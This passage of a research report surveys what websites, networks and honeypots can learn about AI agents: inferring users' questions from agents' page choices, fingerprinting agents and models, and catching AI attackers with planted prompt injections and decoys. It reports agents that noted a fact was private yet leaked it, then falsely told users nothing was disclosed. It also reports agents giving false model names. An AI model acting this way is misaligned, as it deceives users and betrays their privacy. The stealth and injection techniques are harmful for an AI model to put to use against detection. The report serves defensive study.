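where e is the error rate and H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). With four options and an error rate of 6.2%, this gives about 1.6 bits. With 16 options, accuracy fell to 50%, and the formula gives only about 1 bit instead of the theoretical four. Other signals were less reliable than the choice itself. The order of an agent's requests identified the right option 67.9% of the time, and their timing 58.6%.

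Liang and colleagues built SNOOP, a system that collects a series of such choices from one agent and has a language model reconstruct the user's question from them. They tested it on four agents, including Codex, each running on three models. The agents worked on 500 questions from the question-and-answer network StackExchange and on 378 turns of conversation by 26 personas.

SNOOP's scores also use F1, but here precision is the share of recovered concepts that are correct, and recall is the share of the question's concepts that SNOOP recovered. A near miss, such as "endocrine disease" when the question was about type 2 diabetes, earns half a point.

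The paper gives an example of scoring an observer's guesses about a user's profile. The user lives in the Netherlands, is a software engineer, studied computer science and likes cycling. The observer makes five guesses. The country, job and hobby are right, "technical degree" is half right, and acid reflux is wrong, for a total of 3.5 points. Precision is 3.5 out of five guesses (0.70), recall is 3.5 out of four true facts (0.875), and F1 is about 0.78.

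On the StackExchange questions, SNOOP's average F1 for concepts was 0.89. On the conversations, it was 0.79 for concepts and 0.80 for facts about the user. Questions about finance were among the easiest to recover, at 0.93, while technology questions scored 0.63. SNOOP was worse at inferring what the user wanted to do with a subject, such as compare options or get a recommendation. It chose correctly among six such aims about 70% of the time for the StackExchange questions and 65% for the conversations.

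A language model can produce a plausible question from very little, so the researchers checked whether the agents' choices mattered. In tests with Codex on StackExchange questions, replacing the choices with random ones cut the F1 for concepts from 0.81 to 0.10. Given only the broad field of the question, the language model scored 0.13. This is strong evidence that the information came from the choices.

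The main uncertainty is how often an agent would meet such a site in ordinary use. The researchers ran the experiment on a stored copy of part of the web, where they added a link to SNOOP's site to 2,600 pages, chosen because agents had opened them early in trial runs. Even so, SNOOP obtained usable choices in only 94% of StackExchange trials and 83% of conversation trials. The F1 scores leave out the failures, and counting those as zero would lower the average concept scores to roughly 0.84 and 0.66. On the open web, an attacker would have to get links onto pages that the agent visits, and the failure rate could be far higher.

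*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) found that an ordinary website can learn from an agent's choices without any planted link. In the tests, an agent learned a private fact about the user on one site and then carried out a task on another. The user had told it not to reveal personal details to any website. The second site always offered a general option that completed the task as well as the more specific ones.

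In one case, the agent read a membership list showing that the user belonged to a trade union. It then had to register the user for a community event, either through one of several organisations or without naming one. Agents that had read the list registered through the union in 90.3% of sessions, which disclosed the user's membership to the event's website.

Across 20 types of private fact and six models, agents that knew a fact chose the option matching it in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions and the general option in 31.2%. Agents that knew a different fact of the same type chose that matching option only 1.2% of the time, and agents that had learned no private fact chose the general option 87.2% of the time. These comparisons rule out a general preference for certain options. The researchers also shuffled the options in every session, so a habit of picking the first one cannot explain the result.

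In 1,383 sessions, agents wrote in their own notes that they must not share the fact, yet in 56.7% of those sessions they went on to make a choice that revealed it to the website. In 34.5% of all sessions with a leak, the agent's final message wrongly assured the user that it had disclosed nothing personal.

Some facts leaked much more than others. Shahriar and colleagues measured how much more often agents picked an option when they knew a fact than when they did not. The difference was between 73 and 96 percentage points for facts such as occupation, subscription level and ownership of a document, but below 3 for the identity of the user's bank or health provider. Agents evidently recognized some disclosures as sensitive but not others. They also leaked a fact more often when the earlier task had required them to use it (71 points, against 32 when it had not), apparently because they were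 then more likely to write it in their notes.

The sites in these tests were simple and artificial, and each one offered an option that matched the secret. On a real site, an observer can learn only about distinctions that the site's options reflect. All the agents used the same harness, which kept the full history of the session. A harness that cleared or condensed the history between sites might leak less.

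### Why content filters miss it

A filter on outgoing content checks what the agent sends for private material, such as a name, an account number or a passage from a confidential memo. When the manufacturer's agent requests the page about debts, the request contains no such material, and any visitor could send the same one. But the agent's choice of that page over the others reveals information, and the site's operator can interpret the choice because they know which other pages were available.

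Liang and colleagues tried four existing defences against SNOOP. One marks web content as untrusted before the model reads it, one filters what goes into and out of the agent's tools, one checks that each action serves the user's task, and one tracks where confidential data goes. None lowered SNOOP's F1 by more than 0.03. Opening a relevant page serves the user's task, so checking the agent's actions against that task gives no reason to block it. The researchers' own defence, which hides the agent's choices among extra page requests, cut the concept score to 0.39.

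For comparison, the researchers also planted instructions telling the agents to send private data to an outside address. This worked in only 0.38% of trials. So an agent that reliably refuses to hand over a secret may still reveal a lot about it through the pages it opens.

### How the three observers compare

Liang and colleagues ran versions of all three methods on the same agents and questions. The table shows what access each observer needs, what it tries to recover and how well it did.

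| Observer | Access needed | Detail recovered | StackExchange questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper on a cloud agent | Encrypted traffic between the user and the agent | One broad category | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Network provider | Names of the sites that the agent contacts | Broad topics or groups of traits | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Website | Requests to its own pages, and a link that brings the agent there | Specific concepts and personal facts | 0.89 | 0.80 |

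The scores are only roughly comparable. The eavesdropper's score is the share of correct answers, the other two are F1 scores, and each method had a different target. Zhang and colleagues used the eavesdropper's method to tell agents apart, but here it was used to sort conversations by topic, which it was not designed to do. Liang and colleagues warn that adapting the older methods may have weakened them.

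Despite these reservations, the network provider's score of 0.08 on conversations is a reason to doubt that it could profile real users as well as Jeong and colleagues' results suggest. Its score of 0.73 on single questions is consistent with their finding that a list of sites reveals the general topic.

A website's operator can work out the agent's task in the finest detail and needs no special position on the network, but is also the observer who depends most on what the agent happens to do. If the manufacturer's agent read the rival's filings only on the regulator's site, the rival would not see any of the agent's choices.

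## Can a website tell that its visitor is an AI agent?

When the imaginary manufacturer's agent opens the page about the rival's debts, the visit may look just like a private investor's in the rival's log. Some agents declare what they are. Otherwise, the website's operator has to infer what the visitor is from its connection, browser and behavior on the page.

### Names, addresses and signatures

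Web requests normally include a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software sending the request. Anthropic's crawler, for example, uses the name ClaudeBot. Website owners can set rules for each name in a file called robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent twelve automated tools, including six AI agents, to decoy websites. Robots.txt kept out only one tool, the conventional scraping program Scrapy. A filter that rejected known bots by name did no better, since agents that work through an ordinary browser generally send that browser's user-agent string.

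A declared name is also weak evidence because the sender can choose any name. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to Target Credentials*, published in August 2026, describes a group of scanners that used the names of 13 AI crawlers from eight companies. The scanners were looking for passwords and access keys in files exposed by badly configured servers. Requests under six of the names came from the same 824 network addresses in almost equal volume, and the scanners' ClaudeBot string was identical to Anthropic's. A site that admitted ClaudeBot by name would have let these scanners in, and a site that blocked the name in response would also have blocked Anthropic's real crawler. The false names don't suggest that an AI agent was behind the scans, since any scanning program can send them.

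AI companies publish the network addresses that their crawlers use, so a site can check whether a visitor using a crawler's name comes from one of that crawler's addresses. This catches simple impersonation, but *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that many agents run on rented cloud machines. The cloud company and the agent's provider both list the same addresses, and little ties them to the provider. An agent on a user's laptop has the user's own address, which no published list will include.

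Meunier and Major, of Cloudflare and Google, propose that agents sign their requests instead. Under their protocol, Web Bot Auth, an agent's provider keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key at a web address. The agent uses the secret key to sign part of each request, including at least the site's name and the times when the signature takes effect and expires. It sends the signature with the public key's address. The site fetches the public key, checks the signature, and can store the key for later visits. An impostor who copies a crawler's name still can't produce a new signature that passes the check without the secret key.

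A valid signature shows only that someone with a key published at that web address signed the message. It does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether it has permission to be there. If the signature covers only the site's name, anyone who observes it can reuse it for any page on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. An agent can also abandon its web address and start again under a new one. The protocol is not designed to prevent this, because it is meant for honest agents that want sites to recognise them.

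In September 2026, Web Bot Auth was still a draft. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, had recently adopted it and intended it to become a standard. Some agents already sign their requests, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, whose signatures Fayolle and colleagues saw. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) lists four agents that do not take part in Web Bot Auth: OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern. A site can therefore learn very little from an unsigned request, because it could come from one of these agents or from a person.

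### The disputes over Perplexity's agents

The AI search company Perplexity has had two public disputes over undeclared visits. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, accused Perplexity of getting around sites' blocks on its declared crawlers. Cloudflare said Perplexity fetched pages from IP addresses outside its published list, using the user-agent string of an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that fetching a page to answer a user's question is different from crawling, and that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. Outsiders can't easily tell whose traffic it was when the visits don't reliably identify their sender.

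Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can shop for the user. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

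Amazon complained that Perplexity failed to disclose when its agent was shopping for someone, as Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) reports. Amazon also argued that it has to filter out AI-generated traffic before it charges advertisers for views, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Perplexity compared its assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout, and called Amazon's reading of the hacking law an "alarming expansion".

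In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop its AI shopping agent from accessing Amazon, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled the order on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's machine. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left this ruling in place on 10 September.

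The case has gone back to the district court, and Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service. But under the ruling, websites can make little use of hacking law against an undeclared agent that runs on a customer's computer. A site has to recognise such agents before it can keep them out.

### Clues in the connection and the browser

Fayolle and colleagues tested how well a site could recognise agents without relying on them to identify themselves. Their decoy websites recorded 1,383 usable visits in January and February 2026, some from AI agents and others from conventional tools. For comparison, the researchers also visited the sites by hand, using the same two laptops that ran the local tools. They then trained a classifier on 80% of the visits and had it name the source of the rest, leaving out simple scrapers that do not use a browser.

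| Evidence | What the site can see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The address and the network it belongs to | 0.60 |
| Start of the encrypted connection | The encryption options that the visitor's software offers | 0.45 |
| Both of these together | | 0.81 |
| HTTP headers and browser | Browser version, screen size, permissions, number of processor cores | 0.93 |
| Everything | | 0.99 |

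The network address is most useful for detecting agents that run in the cloud. ChatGPT Agent always arrived through Cloudflare's infrastructure, and a commercial database identified most of its addresses as belonging to data centres. However, the cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern sent their requests through home internet connections on more than 30 different networks, and the database flagged only 1% to 2% of those connections.

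An encrypted connection begins with a message in which the visitor's software lists the encryption methods it supports. The list depends on the software, and ChatGPT Agent's was so unusual that the classifier recognised it every time from this message alone. Agents that controlled an ordinary copy of Chrome often sent the same lists as Chrome did when the researchers used it themselves.

Request headers and the browser itself reveal more. A script on the page can read details such as screen size and the number of processor cores. ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 cores and a screen of 1,280 by 960 pixels, a size no other tool reported. Contradictions between the headers and the browser can also help identify an agent. The user-agent string of one agent, Crawl4AI, gave an older browser version than the browser reported to the script.

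Such contradictions help explain why stealth modes, which are supposed to make an agent look less automated, often had the opposite effect. In stealth mode, Crawl4AI passed one check it normally failed, but failed two it normally passed. Browser Use's cloud version failed two additional checks in stealth mode, probably because its traffic came from data centres with a poor reputation instead of home connections. The classifier could hardly tell Browser Use's stealth mode from its normal mode by browser details, so stealth mode had changed few of the details that a site could see.

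### Clues in typing, scrolling and clicking

A site can also track what a visitor does on the page. Wang and colleagues built a decoy website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and replied to a forum post. Seven agents completed 1,000 runs each. Five were commercial products (Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet and Manus) and two were open source (Browser Use and Skyvern). The researchers also collected 546 recordings from 56 students, who used their own computers.

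Mouse movement distinguished agents from people most clearly. A person's pointer travels towards a button, while every agent's pointer jumped straight to where it clicked. Typing also separated agents from people, and often from one another. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus pressed individual keys, with average gaps of less than a hundredth of a second between them. The students typed far more slowly and much less regularly. When agents scrolled, the page jumped instead of moving smoothly.

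Some habits were unique to one agent. Skyvern repeatedly typed a phrase, deleted it and typed an equivalent one, perhaps because it was trying out several answers from its model. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but still pasted with the keyboard shortcut for Windows and Linux.

Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the seven agents and the students. The table gives its average F1, which combines precision and recall. For the last column, they trained it on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third.

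| Evidence | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|
| Browser details | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The fall from 0.999 suggests that the classifier had partly learned how each agent handled particular forms. Adding browser details restored most of the accuracy, but the agents ran in the same environments in training and testing. A real site would rarely have seen an agent running on a given visitor's computer before.

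Behaviour also takes time to observe. Accuracy stopped improving after about one minute with both kinds of evidence, and after about three minutes with behaviour alone. An agent that opens one page, reads it and leaves may give a site almost no behaviour to analyse. For example, if the manufacturer's agent only downloads documents, it never types anything.

Fayolle and colleagues got 93% accuracy from browser details and request headers, whereas Wang and colleagues conclude that browser fingerprints alone cannot reliably identify agents. Most of this apparent disagreement comes from which visitors shared a computer and which details the researchers recorded.

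In Wang and colleagues' test, the classifier's errors came mainly from Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome. These agents used similar browsers on the same machines and could produce identical fingerprints. Atlas ran only on a Mac, so the classifier learned to attribute that Mac's fingerprint to Atlas and mislabelled the other two. The classifier did not confuse agents with students, but the students' different computers would have set them apart anyway. Wang and colleagues warn that agents and people might well share fingerprints in practice.

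Fayolle and colleagues used a different set of browser details, including how the browser responds when a page checks its permission to use sensors or notifications. Browser Use denied most of these permissions by default, while Claude for Chrome responded much as the researchers' own browsers did. A browser fingerprint mostly describes a machine and its settings, so it can identify an agent with unusual settings more easily than one that works inside a customer's normal browser. All the human visits came from the researchers on their two laptops, so the 93% may also partly reflect how those browsers were set up.

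### Can a site tell which model it is?

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, studied whether a site that already knows its visitor is an agent can tell which model is behind it. An attacker who identified the model could choose inputs known to mislead it. The researchers ran 14 models through the same harness on four sets of tasks, two on Wikipedia and two on Amazon. A script recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and page changes. The researchers used these records to calculate 41 features for each session, such as the average gap between clicks and how far down the page the agent scrolled.

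The headline F1 of 96% is for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions, although the paper in one place calls it a macro F1, which is an average over all the models. The best type of classifier had a macro F1 of 73% to 79%, depending on the set of tasks, which is still about ten times what guessing would achieve.

The pace of a model's actions was the strongest clue. When the researchers added random pauses, accuracy dropped sharply, but a classifier trained on sessions with such pauses regained most of the lost accuracy by relying more on what the agent did. The classifier also detected more than skill. UI-TARS-1.5, which answered 3% of one set of questions correctly, was among the easiest models to identify, while Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% correctly and was harder to identify than most.

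Models were hard to identify early in a session. Averaged over the four sets of tasks, macro F1 was 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, compared with 0.75 for complete sessions. A site operator who wanted to treat each model differently would therefore often have to serve several pages before having a good guess at which model was visiting.

The results were also much weaker when the test differed from the training.

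| What changed between training and testing | Macro F1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Only the individual questions or products | 0.73 to 0.79 | 0.07 |
| The set of tasks, on the same website | 0.41 to 0.56 | 0.07 |
| The website | 0.26 to 0.30 | 0.07 |
| The harness (test with six models) | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.17 |

The classifier did no better than chance when the harness changed, even though the models were the same. The harness determines which actions are available and how the model sees the page, so the classifier had learned to recognise combinations of model and harness. Training on sessions from both harnesses brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. A site operator can therefore cover several harnesses but has to collect examples from each.

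The classifier can only identify models that were in its training data. Lugoloobi and colleagues left out one model at a time and tested whether the classifier could flag that model's sessions as unfamiliar. They measured how often it rated a random session from the left-out model as less familiar than a random session from a model it was trained on, so guessing would score 0.5. Most models scored above 0.6, and GPT-5.4 scored highest at 0.84. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when it was included in training, scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets, so a site encountering it for the first time would probably have mistaken it for another model.

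### Detecting an agent, blocking it and doing either on a live site

An agent that a site could detect may still get past the site's defences. The nine protected sites in Fayolle and colleagues' study used defences such as CAPTCHAs, calculations that the visitor's browser must complete, and Cloudflare's free tools, and two of the sites combined several of these. The open-source agent OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome (running Sonnet 4.5) got through all nine. Yet the researchers' classifier, which used every kind of evidence, identified almost every visit correctly.

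Conversely, a site can block an agent without detecting it. Claude for Chrome failed one CAPTCHA when it ran on a different model, Opus 4.5. It found the right place to click but did not manage to click it. ChatGPT Agent got stuck on a Cloudflare check that never finished loading. A person with a faulty browser might have had the same trouble. Some sites may also want to detect agents without blocking them, for instance to let a customer's agent buy a train ticket but leave it out of the visitor statistics.

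Wang and colleagues report that their own classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's free tools detected one. Those tools fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus declares itself and appears in Cloudflare's directory of bots. Cloudflare also stopped some requests from the servers behind Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent, but all three still finished their tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cloudflare, because the researchers trained their classifier on the same agents and three tasks. They also did not test Cloudflare's paid products. Still, the results show that site owners should not expect the free controls to stop agents that use an ordinary browser and do not declare themselves.

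Test conditions can affect the results for a defence as well as for a classifier. When Fayolle and colleagues ran cURL, a basic download program, from their university, one of Cloudflare's free tools did not stop it, even though cURL sends its own name. They think the university's addresses had too good a reputation to arouse suspicion. The tool might have stopped the same program if they had run it from a rented server.

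None of these studies measured accuracy on the live web. Their classifiers chose from a short list of known visitors, while a real site receives new agents, unfamiliar browsers and unlabelled programs. Longer lists are harder even in the laboratory. On one set of questions, Lugoloobi and colleagues' macro F1 fell from 0.97 with two candidate models to 0.78 with 14. Agents also change. ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint varied during Wang and colleagues' experiment, and several tools changed noticeably during the four-month honeysite study.

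The most important unknown for a site owner is how often a detector would mistake a person for an agent. Wang and colleagues' best classifier made no such mistakes, but it was tested on only about 110 human recordings, a fifth of the 546 collected. The true error rate could therefore plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, most alerts would be wrong on a site where one visitor in a hundred is an agent. The students were also a narrow sample. People who fill in forms with a password manager, or who use a keyboard or assistive software instead of a mouse, might look more like agents than any of the students did.

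## Can an attacked system tell that an AI agent is behind the attack?

A website that looks for AI agents among its visitors may mistake a customer for an agent. Defenders who set up a honeypot largely avoid that mistake because a honeypot has no customers, but they still have to work out whether the intruder is a person, a script or an AI agent.

### Why any contact with a decoy is informative

A decoy server does no real work, so nobody has a reason to use it, and a visitor probably found it while looking for targets. This largely avoids the base-rate problem, in which false alerts outnumber correct ones because intruders are rare. Suppose a decoy gets 100 visitors in a week, and 90 are looking for a way in while ten are search engines or researchers mapping the internet. An alarm that goes off at every visit would be right 90% of the time.

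A decoy inside a company's own network should have even fewer innocent visitors. In *We asked an AI to attack an Active Directory lab*, Schoenhentz (2026) describes an AI agent attacking a practice network that contained a honeypot made by Trapster. The agent's first scan touched the honeypot, and a firewall automatically blocked the agent's address. This was a vendor's demonstration of its own product in a single lab, so it illustrates the principle but is weak evidence of how often the method works. The block also did not depend on the attacker being an AI, since a person running the same scan would have triggered it too.

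An ordinary honeypot can therefore detect an intruder without showing what kind of intruder it is. To pick out AI agents, defenders need to find something language models do that people and scripts don't.

### Palisade's honeypot

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes an early attempt to detect AI agents behind attacks, made by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the risks of AI. The researchers modified a standard honeypot that imitates a server with remote login, and planted prompt injections in the login message, in files and in the output of common commands. A prompt injection is text written to pass for an instruction when a model comes across it during its work. These injections contained instructions to give a response that an attacker would otherwise have no reason to give.

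Scripts don't understand such requests, so a visitor that complied was probably a language model or a person. Reworr and Volkov used response time to tell the two apart. In their trials, agents running on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, whereas a person needs several seconds to read a request and type an answer. They still needed the injections, because most of the ordinary bots that visited the honeypot also replied within 1.7 seconds.

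The honeypot ran at ten internet addresses for about three months. It recorded 8,130,731 attempts, and the researchers found eight potential AI agents among them. One of these had a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another complied with the injection but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so the researchers suspected it was a person.

Eight in eight million is about one in a million, which suggests that agents that followed prompt injections made up very little of the traffic to these servers around the end of 2024. The count does not show how many attackers were using AI. An agent that ignored the injection would have looked like any other bot, and an attacker who used a model only to write a script would not have been counted. Attackers using capable agents against valuable targets may also have had no interest in a poorly protected public server.

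Attempts are a poor measure of how many attackers there are, because a simple script can make an enormous number of attempts. On Palisade Research's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, the busiest address had made 156,368 attempts by December 2025.

The true number of agents could also be lower than eight, because a test that mistakenly flagged just one in a million ordinary attempts would have produced about eight detections. By December 2025, the dashboard showed 16,629,593 attempts and 14 potential agents, three of which had also passed the speed test. The detection rate was still just under one in a million. The 14 detections came from only seven addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate agents.

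### Attack frameworks in late 2026

Attack frameworks that let a language model carry out reconnaissance and break-ins with little human help have since become easy to obtain. The most common is ARTEX. Its developer withdrew the code from the sharing site GitHub on 8 October 2026, but copies continued to spread. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) offers guidance against the "machine-speed intrusions" that attackers carry out with ARTEX and similar tools.

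Shadowserver, a foundation that monitors the internet for security problems, scans every day for exposed installations of 15 such frameworks. Its *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) reports about 4,200 exposed installations on 23 November. On most days, around 70% were ARTEX. The scans detect installed software, not attacks, and security teams use some of these frameworks to test their own systems with permission.

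Shadowserver also runs honeypots, which logged more than 10,000 events between 9 and 23 November from more than 80 addresses that Shadowserver had identified as running attack frameworks. Those addresses amount to about 2% of the number of exposed installations. The rest could have been idle, attacking other targets, sending their traffic through other addresses or doing authorised work.

The 10,000 events can't be compared directly with Palisade's eight agents, because Palisade looked for visitors that behaved like a language model, while Shadowserver looked for traffic from addresses where it could see an attack framework installed. Some of the events may have come from other software on those machines, and one agent can produce many events. Still, attackers' use of agents has very probably grown. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* found 21 addresses running one framework, CyberStrikeAI,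 between 20 January and 26 February 2026. Shadowserver found about 500 exposed installations of it in November. The organisations' different methods are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Totals collected over several months are harder to interpret. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports 8,427 addresses with an exposed ARTEX control panel between June and late November. A panel that moved to a new address is counted twice, and many of the panels belong to researchers or professional security testers. The median panel was reachable for only eight days, so the number running at any one time was far lower than 8,427.

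Defenders also can't recognise an attacker's machine if its traffic reaches them through other connections. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign that the cloud security company Wiz linked, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations. Almost every request came through a different home or internet provider's connection, and a single target received requests from more than 220 addresses, so a list of known attacking machines would have been of little use.

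The agents in this campaign were also conspicuous because they labelled their own work. They put words such as "pentest" (short for penetration test, an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses) and "recon" in the names of accounts and other things they created, along with task numbers that rose as the campaign continued. The numbering helped Wiz connect attacks on different victims. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) likewise reports that autonomous agents used standard tools but left distinct traces of how they operated.

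These cases are good evidence that victims can sometimes recognise an agent from their own logs, but they are a weak basis for estimating how often this happens. Investigators write up the attacks they recognise as the work of an agent, and an agent that left no such labels might be mistaken for a script or a person. Both reports also come from companies that sell security products. Even when an agent leaves a label, the label doesn't identify who is running it. McCarthy and Ramati stress that the activity attributed to ARTEX comes from many unrelated operators.

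By 17 November 2026, the public catalogue *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) had listed 289 reported attacks since 2023 and graded the AI involvement as confirmed in 146 of them. The evidence for that grade includes prompts that investigators recovered and a model provider's own records. A victim's own logs would hardly contain the provider's records. The reports name a model in only 119 of the 289 cases.

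### Decoys that don't rely on prompt injection

Palisade's method works only on agents that follow planted instructions, and developers increasingly train models to resist these. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents 15 techniques for disrupting or exposing AI intruders. Most of the techniques do not use prompt injection. Some use honey-tokens (planted data that exposes an intruder) designed to attract language models.

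The researchers tested their defences on 11 practice machines of the kind used in hacking competitions and protected all of them. A defence can stop an agent without identifying it, so this 100% protection rate does not measure how often a honey-token would reveal an agent, or how often a person would set one off.

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) go further and try to identify the model and harness behind an attack. Reworr had also worked on Palisade's honeypot. The title refers to a story in the Book of Judges in which how people pronounced "shibboleth" revealed who they were.

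A defender normally sees only the requests that reach the attacked system and the commands the intruder runs there. The model's reasoning and its exchanges with the harness stay on the attacker's side. Pasquini and colleagues mention an earlier case in which investigators identified both the model and the harness, but only because the attacker had accidentally left session logs and configuration files exposed.

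Their solution is to offer the agent something useful for its task but require it to fill in some documentation first. One of their decoys imitates a server that holds access keys for a group of substations. To get the keys, the agent has to name the model it runs on and then write several short texts, such as a log entry and a note on how to undo the planned change. Real companies often require this sort of record. The requests do not tell the model to abandon its task, so it should be less likely to treat them as a prompt injection.

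### Measuring how well a question separates agents

Some actions reveal more than others. Almost any agent would open a server's front page in the same way, but two agents asked to explain a change will probably explain it differently. Pasquini and colleagues call each action that an intruder can take, together with whatever the intruder supplies, a gate. They define a gate's discriminative power, δ, as the average total variation distance between what different agents supply:

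δ = average of TV(P, Q) over all pairs of different agents.

Here P and Q describe how often each of two agents supplies each possible input. The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

Suppose a form has a field where agents write either X or Y. One agent writes X 70% of the time and Y 30%, and another writes X 20% of the time and Y 80%. The distance between them is ½(|0.7 − 0.2| + |0.3 − 0.8|) = 0.5. It would be 0 if both agents wrote X equally often, and 1 if one always wrote X and the other always wrote Y.

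If the two agents are equally likely to be the intruder, a defender's best guess from one answer is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the distance. Here that is 75%. A defender who guesses the first agent on seeing X, and the second otherwise, would be right 70% of the time when the intruder is the first agent and 80% of the time when it is the second. Going by the majority of three independent answers raises the overall chance of being right to 84%.

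The average can hide large differences between pairs. If a third agent also writes X 20% of the time, the three distances are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so δ is about 0.33. The defender can still tell the first agent from the others but cannot tell the other two apart.

Free text allows too many possible inputs for the researchers to calculate δ, so they estimated how separable the agents were by experiment. They had Claude Opus 5 design a decoy, let agents running on five hard-to-distinguish models attack it, and had another AI agent try to sort the recorded attacks by source. Their system then asked the attacking agents whether they had suspected a trap and used the answers to revise the decoy.

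### Identifying the model

The main test used 15 models. Most ran in three general-purpose harnesses, and Claude Opus 5 also ran in Claude Code. In each run, the agent had one of seven tasks, such as getting into the system or finding sensitive data.

Agents readily named their models, though not always truthfully. In 32% of runs, the agent gave at least one false name, usually a retired model's name or a placeholder. One agent running on Grok 4.6 tried to connect 123 times under 69 different spellings of various names, and gave its true name only once. The researchers discard names that agents commonly give falsely, then accept the first plausible name that remains. This identified the model correctly in 89% of runs, compared with 76% when they took the first name given.

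When there is no usable name, the method compares the agent's writing with that of known models. It counts short sequences of characters, gives more weight to unusual ones, and picks the model with the most similar pattern. Adding a new model requires only a few writing samples.

| Decoy | Name only | Writing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with access keys | 88% | 45% | 91% |
| Desk that approves changes | 90% | 54% | 92% |
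| Remote login server | 84% | Not collected | Not applicable |

Random guessing among 15 models would be right about 7% of the time, so the writing does help identify the model. But the overall accuracy of about 90% comes mostly from agents that gave their own model's name, and adding the writing improved accuracy by only two or three percentage points. Results varied by model, from 100% for Grok 4.6 to 79% for Hy3.

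When the classifier used only the agent's writing, its accuracy fell by no more than four points with a harness it had never seen, and by no more than nine with a task it had never seen. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier for browsing agents, by contrast, did no better than chance in a new harness. The likely reason is that the harness affects how an agent clicks and scrolls far more than it affects the agent's wording.

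Pasquini and colleagues also describe a related method, Trace, which identifies a model's family from the commands an agent types on a honeypot. It was right in 98% of sessions, but the test covered only seven models and one scenario. The lower figure in *Say Shibboleth* comes from a harder test, so it does not mean that the method there is worse.

### Identifying the harness

Since the harness has little effect on an agent's writing, a fourth decoy tests for differences in how harnesses handle ordinary work. Some harnesses hide part of a password before passing it to the model, so a shortened password in a later request suggests that the agent is using one of them. Harnesses also differ in how long they wait for a slow reply and in whether they run several actions at once.

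The decoy identified the right harness in 92% of runs across four harnesses. The researchers wrote the rules from the harnesses' published code before the test, so they could not have fitted the rules to the results. Clear signs led to a correct identification in 44% of runs, and weaker signs did so in another 47%. Three of the six failures were sessions too short to give enough evidence. In the other three, the model's actions hid or imitated the harness's usual behaviour.

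The test was small, apparently with only 15 runs for each harness except Claude Code. Claude Code had the highest accuracy, at 96%, but it ran only with Claude Opus 5, so the model's behavior may have contributed to the result.

### When agents give false names

An attacker who knows about such decoys may tell the agent to lie. Pasquini and colleagues gave six models a standing instruction to give a false name, and the agents complied in 92% of runs. The share of runs in which an agent gave its correct name fell from 95% to 8%. The accuracy of identifying the model from its writing alone barely changed, from 81% to 77%.

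That 77% shows that the lie had little effect on the agents' writing, but it probably overstates how well the method works in general. In the main test, the same six models averaged only about 53% on writing alone. The false-name test used one task, one decoy and one harness for each model, which may have made the writing easier to classify.

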